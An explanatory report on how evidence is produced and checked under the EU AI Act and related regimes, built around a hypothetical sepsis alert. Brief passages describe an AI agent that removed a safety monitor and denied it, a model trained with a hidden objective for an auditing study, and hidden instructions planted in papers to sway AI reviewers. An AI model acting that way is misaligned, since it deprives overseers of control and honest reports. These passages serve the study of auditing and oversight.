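| Entry | What the records contain | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
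| Model version | Version 2.3, with the hash of the model file | Was this the version that the notified body assessed? |
| Inputs | Six vital signs and four of the five blood results; the fifth was 31 hours old, so the software ignored it | Did the alert misjudge good data, or did it lack data? |
| Output | A score of 37 out of 100 at 03:00, and between 36 and 39 every hour until 09:00 | Did the alert come close to firing, and was it running at all? |
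| Threshold | 40, which a hospital manager had raised from 35 on 12 March | Would the company's original setting have produced a warning? |
| What the nurse saw | At 03:12 she opened the patient's page, which showed "no warning" and did not mention the old blood result | Could the screen have reassured her? |
| What the nurse did | She entered a temperature of 38.6 °C at 03:14 and called a doctor at 09:10 | Did she notice a problem without the alert's help, and how soon did she act? |
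| Times | Every entry to the second, from synchronised clocks | Did she look before or after the 03:00 score? |

Without the threshold entry, the investigator would probably decide that the model had failed to recognise this patient. From the entry, she can see that the original setting would have produced a warning at 03:00, six hours and 40 minutes before treatment. The hospital may have had a good reason for raising the threshold, such as reducing false alarms. Her next question is whether the company had told the hospital how many more cases a higher threshold would miss.

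She can also check the entries against each other. If she runs version 2.3 on the recorded inputs, she should get 37 again. If she gets 44, either the log is wrong or the hospital was running different software.

This reconstruction is possible only because the alert logged scores below the threshold. If a company logged only the warnings to save space, its log would contain nothing about a missed case. Before anyone is harmed, an auditor can test for this by choosing a patient who never triggered a warning and asking for that patient's scores.

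The alert's own log is unlikely to contain everything in the table. The temperature and the page view are probably in the hospital's record system, and the call to the doctor may be only in the telephone system or the nurse's notes. The investigator needs these systems to use the same patient and staff identifiers and to have clocks that agree. If the clocks were 15 minutes apart, she could not tell whether the nurse saw the 03:00 result or the one from 02:00.

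### When a log cannot support a finding

Even a complete log of what the software did may not show whether anyone could have overseen the software. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a company can meet at least part of the recording duty in Article 12 and still have no evidence that the oversight required by Article 14 was possible.

The argument covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether a person was able to intervene. It excludes broader judgements, such as whether a system is fair. A record can answer such a question only if the true answer depends on something in the record. If two situations with different answers would leave identical logs, nobody can tell from the log which one occurred. Janssen concludes that the record must contain two things:

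- a "typing", which connects each recorded event to the legal category in question
- the relation on which the answer depends, such as where information came from, who had authority, or whether that authority was valid at the time

Suppose the sepsis log records only the scores and that user 4471 opened the patient's page at 03:12. User 4471 could be the nurse responsible for the patient, with a doctor free to come. Or user 4471 could be a temporary care assistant who isn't allowed to call a doctor, while the responsible nurse is dealing with a cardiac arrest elsewhere. The log would be the same in both cases, but a qualified person could have intervened only in the first.

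To tell the two nights apart, the hospital has to record that user 4471 was the person it had assigned to oversee the alert (the typing). It also has to record that she was on duty with that authority at 03:12, and that a doctor still had time to act (the relation). To show whether she was too busy to use her authority, the record would also have to cover her other patients.

Janssen presents both items as necessary but not sufficient, since a well-structured record can still be false or incomplete, and does not claim that the Act requires any particular format. A planned experiment, which had not been run when the report appeared in July 2026, would give three groups of experts the same cases with records at three levels of detail. The criterion would fail if the group with bare logs did as well as the group with the most detailed records.

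The criterion is close to a truism, and an investigator is rarely limited to one log. She can also ask for the staff rota and the list of people trained to oversee the alert, which provide most of the missing information. But hospitals may not keep old rotas for as long as they keep logs, and rotas and logs may identify staff differently. The criterion is therefore most useful before the system goes live, when the company and the hospital can write down the questions an investigator would ask after a death and check, for each one, whether the same records would be consistent with two different answers.

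### Showing that nobody has changed the log

After a death, both the company and the hospital have a motive to alter the log. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. The software calculates a hash (the short fingerprint also used for datasets) of each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ₙ = hash(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone changes the 03:00 score from 37 to 12, the hash of that entry changes and no longer matches the one used in the next entry. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate every later hash, including the most recent. If an outsider already holds a copy of the most recent hash, the recalculated one will not match it.

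Hash-chained logs take up little storage and can be checked quickly. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) built one from 45 real working sessions of AI coding agents. It held 42,398 events in 15.2 megabytes, a fifth of the size of the raw logs, and a laptop checked the whole chain in about a third of a second. When they altered one entry in the middle, the check detected it. This was the easiest kind of tampering to catch, because they left the later hashes unchanged, whereas a determined forger would recalculate them.

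A Merkle tree lets someone prove that a single entry belongs to a log without showing the rest. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Each round halves the number of hashes, so a million entries need 20 rounds. To prove that the 03:00 entry is in the log, the hospital supplies the entry and 20 other hashes, one from each level of the tree. The investigator combines them and checks that the result matches the root that an outsider has held since before the investigation. With SHA-256, the 20 hashes total 640 bytes, and she never sees another patient's scores. Public logs of website security certificates have used this method since 2013.

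As with hashes of datasets, neither method shows that the original entry was true. If the nurse typed 36.8 instead of 38.6, the chain will preserve the wrong temperature.

An intact chain of entries doesn't show that the log is complete. If someone switches logging off from 02:00 to 04:00, the next entry follows the last one and the chain stays intact. The sepsis alert should produce one score per patient per hour, so an auditor can partly check for missing hours by comparing the log with the hospital's list of occupied beds. This check doesn't work for a system that records only unusual events, because the auditor doesn't know how many entries to expect.

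Finally, the company could rebuild the entire chain before any outsider has a copy of a hash. With 1,000 admissions a month and an average stay of five days, the alert calculates about 120,000 scores a month. Khan and Kumar K S found that about 126,000 events could be checked per second. Rebuilding a chain takes similar work, so someone could forge a month's log in roughly a second.

Sending the latest hash to an outsider every hour limits undetected rewriting to entries added since the last hash was sent. The company and the hospital could hold these hashes for each other, since after a death each would want to catch the other altering the log. Article 12 does not mention tampering, but the contents page of the European draft lists a clause on protecting logs.

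### Compliance evidence generated automatically

Some researchers want software to produce much of the evidence for an audit as well. Developers already use a pipeline, an automated series of steps that builds and tests software before release. The pipeline would also check whether the software meets legal requirements and save the results in a form other software can read.

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAL, a format that the US government uses for security checks on cloud services. A compliance officer writes each rule in a file, with a metric, a threshold, the reason for the threshold and what should happen if the system fails. While the model trains, a tool applies the rules, hashes the data and lists the software components. If the system fails a rule, the tool adds an entry to a list of problems to fix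 and can stop the training.

In one trial, the tool ran five checks on a credit-scoring model, using a public dataset of 1,000 people. The model passed four. It failed the check on age because the ratio between age groups in the training data was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50. A second trial, on software that outlines organs in CT scans, produced 37 results, each traceable to its rule. The trials show that the tool runs on two quite different systems, but they did not test whether an outside assessor would accept the files or would find fewer faults without them. The lead author also founded the company that maintains the tool.

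In the credit example, the results table gives a ratio of 0.818 between women and men, which passes the minimum of 0.80, but the text gives 0.787, which fails, and the paper does not explain the difference. The second figure comes from "positive" rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men. But 700 of the 1,000 people in the dataset are good credit risks, so rates this low suggest that "positive" means a bad risk. Comparing good risks instead would give about 65% and 72%, a ratio of 0.90. Software will repeat a badly defined check exactly, so an auditor has to examine the definition as well as the result.

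Paul and Nandy tested their own set of 43 automated checks against audits by lawyers and engineers. Seven of the checks concern logs, including whether they are complete, protected against tampering and kept long enough. The checks found all eight problems the experts had found in a financial advice chatbot, and all four in a system that writes marketing text. Auditing the chatbot with the checks took 18 hours instead of 72, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures the software had flagged.

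Generative systems need more careful logging, as one finding shows. The chatbot's answers were partly random, but the operator had not logged the setting that controlled the randomness for each request. Two customers could ask the same question and get contradictory advice, and the records would not help an investigator explain why.

The time saved is impressive, but the evidence is limited. Paul and Nandy studied only two systems and did not report how often the checks raised false alarms. They also measured success against the manual audits, so problems that both methods missed would not have shown up in the results.

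For the sepsis company, the main benefit would be dated evidence. If the 80% criterion is in a rule file with a protected history, an auditor can see that the company chose it before running the test. She should also ask for the results of every run, because a company can run the same test 30 times with small changes to the model and keep only the result that passed. The pipeline would have caught the late alerts in the company's first test only if somebody had already written a rule about timing.

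### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

The detail that makes logs useful to an investigator also makes them intrusive. The sepsis log contains hourly health data on every patient and records when each nurse opened a page and how long each took to respond. Data protection law allows organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as they need it, so they have to justify both how detailed a log is and how long they keep it.

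VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a German engineering association's summary of the drafts, reports that only logs needed for legal or regulatory purposes should go into long-term storage. Under CEN's European draft, if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the organisation would have to keep the log until someone can identify and attribute that harm. This might take months for a death from sepsis, but a rejected job applicant may not learn for years that a hiring tool was biased.

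The hospital can reduce the intrusion by replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. It could also log a link to the patient's record instead of copying the temperature and blood results, but the link should point to a fixed version of the record. Otherwise, if a nurse corrects the temperature at 10:00, the link will lead to the corrected value instead of the one the alert used at 03:00.

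Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. The usual solution is to keep the personal data outside the chain and store only a hash of the data in it. The hospital can then delete the data without breaking the chain. Before hashing, the hospital should add a long random number to the data, and it should delete that number when it deletes the data. Otherwise, someone could work out a deleted temperature by hashing every plausible value until one matched.

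Logs can also expose information that nobody meant to record. In the raw logs of the coding agents, Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 sessions. Their own log contained no such strings because it filtered the data before storing it. VDE reports that the draft international standard would let outsiders see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion.

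Storage cost depends on the kind of data. At one kilobyte per score, the alert's 120,000 monthly scores take up 120 megabytes a month, and ten years of scores would fit on a cheap memory stick. Cost is therefore not a good reason for the sepsis company to log only the warnings. A camera that saved a 50-kilobyte picture of each of 100,000 passers-by a day would fill about 1.8 terabytes a year.

Trade secrets are a more reasonable concern, but mainly for bulk data. The alert uses only 11 measurements, so a competitor with a few months of inputs and scores could probably train a close copy. The company may therefore want to encrypt the log or keep it on its own servers, but the hospital could not then investigate a death without the company's help. As with training data, trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the log from authorities and notified bodies, which must keep it confidential.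 It is also a weak reason to refuse the hospital one patient's entries, because 24 scores a day reveal very little about how the model works.

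## Examining the evidence: who checks, and with what access

By 2029 the sepsis company has a statement of purpose, a lineage record, test results, a monitoring plan and a log. Its own staff wrote nearly all of them. Their value to the hospital depends on who examines them and how much the examiner can see.

### Four kinds of examiner

| Examiner | When | What it may see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
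| The provider itself | Before the sale | Everything the provider has | It has an interest in the result |
| A notified body | Before the sale, then in periodic audits | Documentation, data, premises; the model as a last resort | The provider chooses and pays it |
| A market surveillance authority | Mostly after release | Documentation, data, premises; source code as a last resort | It can examine only a few of the systems on sale |
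| A hired auditor | Whenever a client asks | Whatever the contract allows | The client can narrow the scope or withhold the report |

The *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, distinguishes internal from third-party assessment. Most stand-alone high-risk systems need only internal assessment. The maker of a hiring tool, for example, checks its own quality management system and the tool's technical documentation against the Act, confirms that it developed the tool as the documentation describes, and signs a declaration. The Act leaves the assessment of nearly all hiring, education and policing systems to their providers, though people often get this wrong. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes notified bodies, which are third-party assessors, as evaluating these systems before deployment.

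Biometric systems are the exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards covering the requirements. Until the EU has cited those standards, providers must use a notified body.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires this. It can ask for more evidence or tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can also enter the premises where the provider develops the system. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have failed.

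The sepsis alert goes through the procedure in device law, but the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union carried most of these powers over to that procedure. The 2026 amendment added the periodic audits. If the training data are found inadequate, the company has to retrain the alert before applying again.

Notified bodies for medical devices must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties begin. Each designation will list the kinds of AI the body may assess, with separate codes for structured data, signals, text and images. The sepsis company needs a body with the code for structured data, which a body that has spent years assessing X-ray software may not have.

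A market surveillance authority has similar access to documents and data, and can also inspect without warning and buy a product under a cover identity. It can demand source code if testing based on the data and documents has proved insufficient. For some systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office takes the national authority's place. The Office's officials can copy records, seal rooms, question staff and appoint outside auditors.

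A hired auditor has no such rights. Some auditors follow a published scheme, such as the one Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed with the certification company CertX and describe in *AI Assessment in Practice*. It has 139 objectives and 260 ways of meeting them. One objective asks the applicant to choose performance metrics, justify the choice and state the expected performance. The certifier would examine the sepsis company's reasons for its metrics, but the scheme does not set a required detection rate. The published version did not yet cover data governance or fairness, so a hospital could not rely on the certificate for either.

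### Certifying a management system or assessing a product

A company that wants evidence to show its customers often gets certified to the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier checks that the company has policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and a way of correcting mistakes, and that staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

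As with EN 18286, the sepsis company could meet this standard in full and still sell a poor alert. Accreditors, who assess certification bodies, treat certifying a management system and certifying a product as different jobs. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* lists ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify management systems and ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products.

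A hospital that receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should first read the certificate's scope. It may cover only one office or product line, and the team that built the alert may work elsewhere.

A check on a manufacturer's procedures can miss a faulty product, as happened with breast implants made by the French company PIP. The company filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. A German notified body had approved PIP's quality system and visited regularly, but it announced its visits, and staff hid the evidence beforehand. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that the notified body had no general duty to inspect without warning or to test the implants, though it had to act on any sign that something was wrong.

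Medical device law now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, while Annex VII of the AI Act mentions only periodic audits. The sepsis company will get unannounced visits because its product is a medical device, but the maker of a face recognition system may not.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two auditors can examine the same claim and offer different degrees of confidence. Accountants distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance, and many AI auditors have borrowed the terms.

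For limited assurance, the auditor mostly asks questions, reads documents and looks for inconsistent figures. She then concludes only that nothing has come to her attention that makes her think the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, she has to gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to a low level, which usually means testing records and repeating calculations. She can then write that, in her opinion, the claim is correct.

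A limited review would probably have missed the problem with the company's original 86% detection rate, since only a comparison of timestamps revealed the 12 late alerts. Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee. A buyer who sees "independently assured" in a brochure should ask whether the assurance was reasonable or limited, because the phrase can describe either and limited assurance is cheaper.

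The AI Act uses neither term. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, makes the largest online platforms pay for yearly audits, and its audit rules require reasonable assurance.

### Examining the sepsis alert

After the death in March 2029, the seventh hospital hires an auditor, and the company agrees to cooperate. The patient's log already shows that a manager raised the alert's threshold from 35 to 40 on 12 March. The hospital wants to know whether this was an isolated case.

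She starts with the scope. The company suggests "version 2.3 as supplied", which would leave out the hospital's new setting, so she insists on "version 2.3 as used on the general wards from 1 October 2028 to 31 March 2029". She writes down the criterion, which is the company's own 80%. The contract also says that both sides will receive the full report.

Then she compares the documents. The instructions for use allow any threshold from 30 to 50 "to suit local conditions", but the technical documentation contains test results only for 35. Two different teams wrote the documents, and each looks fine by itself.

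She chooses the interviewees herself and sees them separately. The hospital manager says nurses were complaining about false alarms and the company's support desk suggested 40. An engineer at the company says nobody should go above 35, but the support desk has never heard this.

She then decides what to sample. The threshold has changed only three times, so she reads every entry. She also has doctors review all of the hospital's roughly 120 sepsis cases in the period, because there are too few to sample. For the training data, she draws random records and traces them to their sources. She also picks some records because they look odd. This is a good way to find problems, but she can't use those records to estimate how common the problems are.

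The case review gives a detection rate of 89% before 12 March, close to what the company claims. Only about 13 cases fall after that date, too few to judge the new setting, so she re-runs the company's test. At a threshold of 35, the alert catches 180 of 200 cases, matching the file. At 40 it catches 156, or 78% (confidence interval about 72% to 83%), and false alarms drop from 10% of patients without sepsis to 7%. For this hospital, the change would mean about 29 fewer false alarms and two or three more missed patients a month. Nobody had seen these figures, although someone might reasonably choose the change.

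She spends two night shifts on the wards to observe the alert in use. On one ward, the tablet that receives warnings is muted. People behave better in front of an auditor, so she also checks the response times logged in the month before she arrived and finds that the ward with the muted tablet was the slowest in the hospital.

Her main finding reads:

- Criterion: the alert catches at least 80% of sepsis cases before treatment.
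- Condition: the instructions permit thresholds up to 50, and at 40 the estimate is 78%.
- Evidence: the instructions, the repeated test and the change entry of 12 March.
- Cause: the company tested one threshold, and its support desk treats the setting as a matter of taste.
- Effect: two or three more missed cases a month at this hospital, and an unknown number elsewhere.
- Action: test every permitted threshold and publish the results, or lock the setting.

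The company may correct factual errors in her report before she issues it, but it may not change her conclusions. The company replies within a week with a revised manual and marks the finding as closed. Three months later she returns, logs in as a hospital manager and types 40. The software accepts the number, so she reopens the finding.

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that assessing one AI system for compliance takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500. Tracing 299 training records to their sources would alone take about 75 hours, so an assessment at that price would probably consist mostly of reading documents.

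### What each level of access reveals

The auditor could re-run the test only because the company gave her the software and the data. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that "black-box" access, in which auditors can only send inputs to a system and look at its outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. They wanted auditors to also have "white-box" access, which lets them inspect and modify the model's internal workings, and "outside-the-box" access to materials such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

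| Access | What the auditor could learn about the sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Documents only | The company tested one threshold but permits many |
| Queries | How the score changes when a blood result is missing or a patient is ten years older |
| The model itself | Which measurements drive the score, and whether any unusual combination switches it off |
| Training data and records | That the company left out 3,100 admissions with no blood results |

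Queries are a poor way to find rare faults. The alert uses 11 measurements. If each could take just ten values, there would be 100 billion combinations, and a million queries would cover 0.001% of them. An auditor with access to the model itself can search for bad combinations much more efficiently.

Whoever runs the system can also make it behave differently during a test. Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars that recognised the standard emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In 2015, American regulators said some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. An auditor who queries a copy on the company's server should at least check that its hash matches that of the hospital's copy.

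Later work on language models supports Casper and colleagues. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. One failure is weak evidence, and the study doesn't show how much the internals and the training data each contributed.

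Developers object that wider access could leak trade secrets or personal data. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work on the developer's premises or through a controlled connection, under legal duties like those that already bind financial auditors. Their answer seems right for the sepsis alert. Annex VII treats the model as more sensitive than the training data, which is strange here, because the data are the health records of 40,000 admissions and the model is one small file.

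### New York's audit law

New York City required thousands of employers to hire auditors, with poor results. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish the audit results and tell applicants about the tool. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

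The audit is a narrow comparison of how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If a tool passes 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 21 / 30 = 0.70. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.80 deserves investigation. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool.

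About five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators looked for evidence of compliance at 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Each employer decides for itself whether its use of a tool meets these criteria, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. The researchers coined "null compliance" to describe cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required.

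Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse figures may have kept them private. Those employers would have had good reason to, because the penalty is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, and a published ratio of 0.70 could help an applicant win a much larger discrimination claim.

The auditors often lacked access as well. Most employers rent their tools, and neither they nor the auditors they hire can usually see the vendor's training data or how its software works. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find 44 public reports, covering 116 audits. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using the tools. Whether that helped applicants depends on how biased the human recruiters were, and no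 law requires anyone to measure that.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025. The Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes. Enforcement relied on complaints, but 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city's helpline went to the wrong place, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

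Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection examined 32 companies, all of which had published audits, and found very little wrong. (Their firm sells such audits.) The Comptroller's staff looked at the same review and identified 17 potential violations, including problems with the auditor's independence and the data. The city could have consulted the experts in its own technology office but hardly did.

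The department agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one in part. It declined to look for violations nobody had complained about, or to find out why it received so few complaints. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement, but *Null Compliance* says it gives the department no such powers. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects the department to enforce more aggressively across its whole field under a new commissioner, with more money and staff.

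The AI Act avoids part of this problem. A provider that claims an exemption from the high-risk class must register the system in an EU database and name the exemption, so authorities have a list to start from. The 2026 amendment weakened the list by dropping the short summary of the provider's reasons. A provider that believes its system falls outside the high-risk categories altogether doesn't have to register it.

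### Effective challenge in banking

New York's auditors could calculate a ratio but had no power to make anyone change the tool. American bank supervisors have long expected more from the people who check a bank's models. In their 2011 guidance, the supervisors asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. They said this depended on incentives, competence and influence.

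On 17 April 2026, three agencies replaced that guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge, and challengers still need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. But it puts less weight on separating them from the developers, saying that the quality of a validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

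Supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from the new guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old version, so many will probably keep their existing review teams. The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies, says the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of both.

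The guidance on bought models would be useful to hospitals. A bank that buys a model is still expected to understand its design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its results, even if the vendor withholds the code. A hospital that followed this practice would have asked the sepsis company for results at a threshold of 40 before raising the threshold.

An auditor can also test for effective challenge by asking the reviewers for the last three models they rejected or forced the developers to change. If there are none in five years, either the developers are unusually good or the reviewers lack influence.

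### Independence, skills and supply

The sepsis company chooses its notified body and pays the fee, so the body has a commercial reason to please it. To limit this, the Act bars notified bodies from offering consultancy that conflicts with their independence, and requires the company to declare that it has not lodged the same application with another body. The company can still ask which bodies are quickest before it applies.

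An internal audit team depends even more on the company. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders put little trust in internal audits, partly because companies rarely publish the results. But internal auditors can see everything and can act before the system is sold.

There may also be too few outside examiners. *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a paper on medical devices, lists the missing standards and the availability of authorities to designate notified bodies among the conditions for smooth assessments. An examiner of the sepsis alert has to understand statistics, hospital work, device law and software, and people with that knowledge can usually earn more building such products.

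Britain tried to build a market for AI assurance rather than make assurance a legal duty. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK in 2024, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy. The department thought their value could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. Independent third-party firms were a fairly small part of the market. The department planned a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and an £11 million innovation fund.

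The government website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so it is safer to read it as a record of that government's plans than as current policy. The roadmap also had a basic weakness, because without a legal duty to be audited, the companies most likely to pay for an audit are those that expect to pass.

### Language models as assessors

If examiners are scarce, language models could read the files. Marino and colleagues built AIReg-Bench to test how well models do this. Real technical documentation is almost always confidential, so the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to write 120 excerpts. The model generated fictional systems for eight high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and wrote passages for each system meant to show compliance with one of five articles of the Act, including those on data, logging and human oversight. The researchers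 instructed it to make a third of the excerpts compliant and to build a breach into the rest. Simpler early instructions had produced breaches that were far too obvious.

Six people with legal training rated how likely the excerpts were to comply, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), with three raters per excerpt. They mostly found the documents plausible but disagreed a good deal about compliance, most of all on data and on accuracy and robustness. One credit-scoring excerpt on risk management got scores of 1, 5 and 5. Agreement among the raters was 0.65, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

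Readers often passed fluent text about a supposedly deficient system. The 80 excerpts with an intended breach received 240 ratings, but the whole set of 360 ratings included only 141 scores of 1 or 2. So in at least 99 of those 240 ratings, about 41%, the reader did not judge the excerpt unlikely to comply. The model may have failed to write the breach it was told to write, or the readers may have missed it.

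Ten language models then did the same task. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Others were lenient, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 54% of the excerpts higher than the experts did and 2% lower. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be harsh, it became less lenient but matched the experts less well on every other measure. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

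But agreement with the experts shows only that a language model reads the text as they do. Nobody in the study could check the text against a real system, because none existed. A language model would have accepted the sepsis company's first test report because the reported 86% exceeded the criterion of 80%, and so would most lawyers.

Marino and colleagues warn that developers could game such readers. The simplest way is to keep rewriting a file until it passes. Suppose a model wrongly passes a deficient file 10% of the time, and each rewrite is an independent attempt. After 20 rewrites, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The company can do this privately with its own copy of the reader, without changing the alert itself. A cruder method is to hide instructions in the text. In 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research preprints containing hidden instructions for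 AI reviewers to be positive.

An authority that uses a language model to review files can make the review harder to game by keeping its choice of model and its instructions secret, and by stripping hidden text from the files. Asking for evidence that good writing can't supply helps more. A language model could read 500 hiring-tool files and list the contradictions in each, such as a permitted threshold that nobody tested. A person should then take some of the files, including a few in which the model found little or nothing wrong, and ask the companies for the raw results.

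## General-purpose models and agents, whose uses are not fixed in advance

Suppose the sepsis company's next product is an assistant for doctors. When the alert fires, the assistant reads the patient's notes, drafts a summary, messages the on-call doctor, moves the patient up the doctor's list and orders antibiotics. It is an agent, a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. It runs on a large language model that the company rents from a supplier that also rents it to banks, law firms and schools.

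The company can write an intended purpose for the assistant, as it did for the alert. The supplier can't write one for the model, because customers decide what to use the model for. This changes all four kinds of evidence, and the company now depends on the supplier for part of each.

### Behaviour specifications

Some developers publish a specification of how a model should behave whatever the task, instead of stating a purpose for it. OpenAI has published one, the Model Spec, since 2024. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

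OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules for a model, which neither the businesses that build on it nor their users can override, and a larger set of defaults, which they can. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. Much of what the sepsis company sees in testing will therefore be default behaviour, which its own instructions to the model may change.

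The October version adds several rules that matter for agents, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* after comparing the two texts. The model should support people's attempts to oversee it, correct it or shut it down, and should report signs that oversight has failed. It should not get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden action to another agent.

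A specification is weaker evidence than a statement of purpose, because OpenAI does not claim that its models already behave as its Model Spec describes. It usually writes the Spec to describe how it expects them to behave up to three months later. Training may lag behind, teach something unintended or fail to cover an unusual situation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week before the Spec was updated, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A regulator could hardly treat the Spec as false advertising, since OpenAI admits that its models may not yet follow it.

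Tests can still show how wide the gap is. OpenAI publishes Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. A few examples can reveal rules that a model ignores, but they are too few to measure rare failures. A model that breaks a rule in 20% of situations has about a one in three chance of passing five scenarios in a row.

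To test the rule on delegation properly, an auditor could forbid the model to send email outside the hospital, give it access to a second agent that can, and ask it to get a letter to a patient's family doctor. The model fails if it asks the second agent to send the letter. If it passes all 299 varied scenarios, she can exclude a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, but only for situations like the ones she wrote. She sampled the sepsis training data from a register of 40,000 admissions, but there is no register of everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do.

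Broad values are harder to test than prohibitions, because two careful graders could easily disagree about whether a summary showed "care". The Spec's worked examples are meant to help, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

The developer can also change the criterion its model is judged against. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI says it adjusts either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec may be right if the rule was bad, but it resembles the sepsis company's temptation to delete the words "before staff have begun to treat it". OpenAI publishes dated versions of the Spec, so an auditor can see which text applied when a model was released and what changed afterwards.

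Even if the model followed the Spec perfectly, that would be little evidence that the assistant works as intended, because the Spec covers only the model. The sepsis company adds its own instructions, tools and patient records, so it has to test the finished assistant against the assistant's own purpose.

### What a builder can get from the model's supplier

The AI Act gives the company two ways to get information from the supplier, depending on what it buys.

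If the company gives a finished general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, a high-risk purpose, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. Under the amended article, the original provider then owes it the same documentation and access for testing that the sepsis company would owe a hospital that retrained its alert. The 2024 text let the original provider avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one, so the company should check the original provider's terms before counting on help.

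If the company instead builds the assistant around a model, Article 25 requires a written agreement with the supplier that sets out the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the company needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Article 53 also requires model providers to give builders documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations, the type and origin of its training data, and how the provider selected that data.

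This will not let an auditor trace a training record back to its source, and the public summary of training content is too general to help. The law also does not set the terms of the written agreement, so a twelve-person company negotiating with one of the world's largest AI developers will probably get the standard contract.

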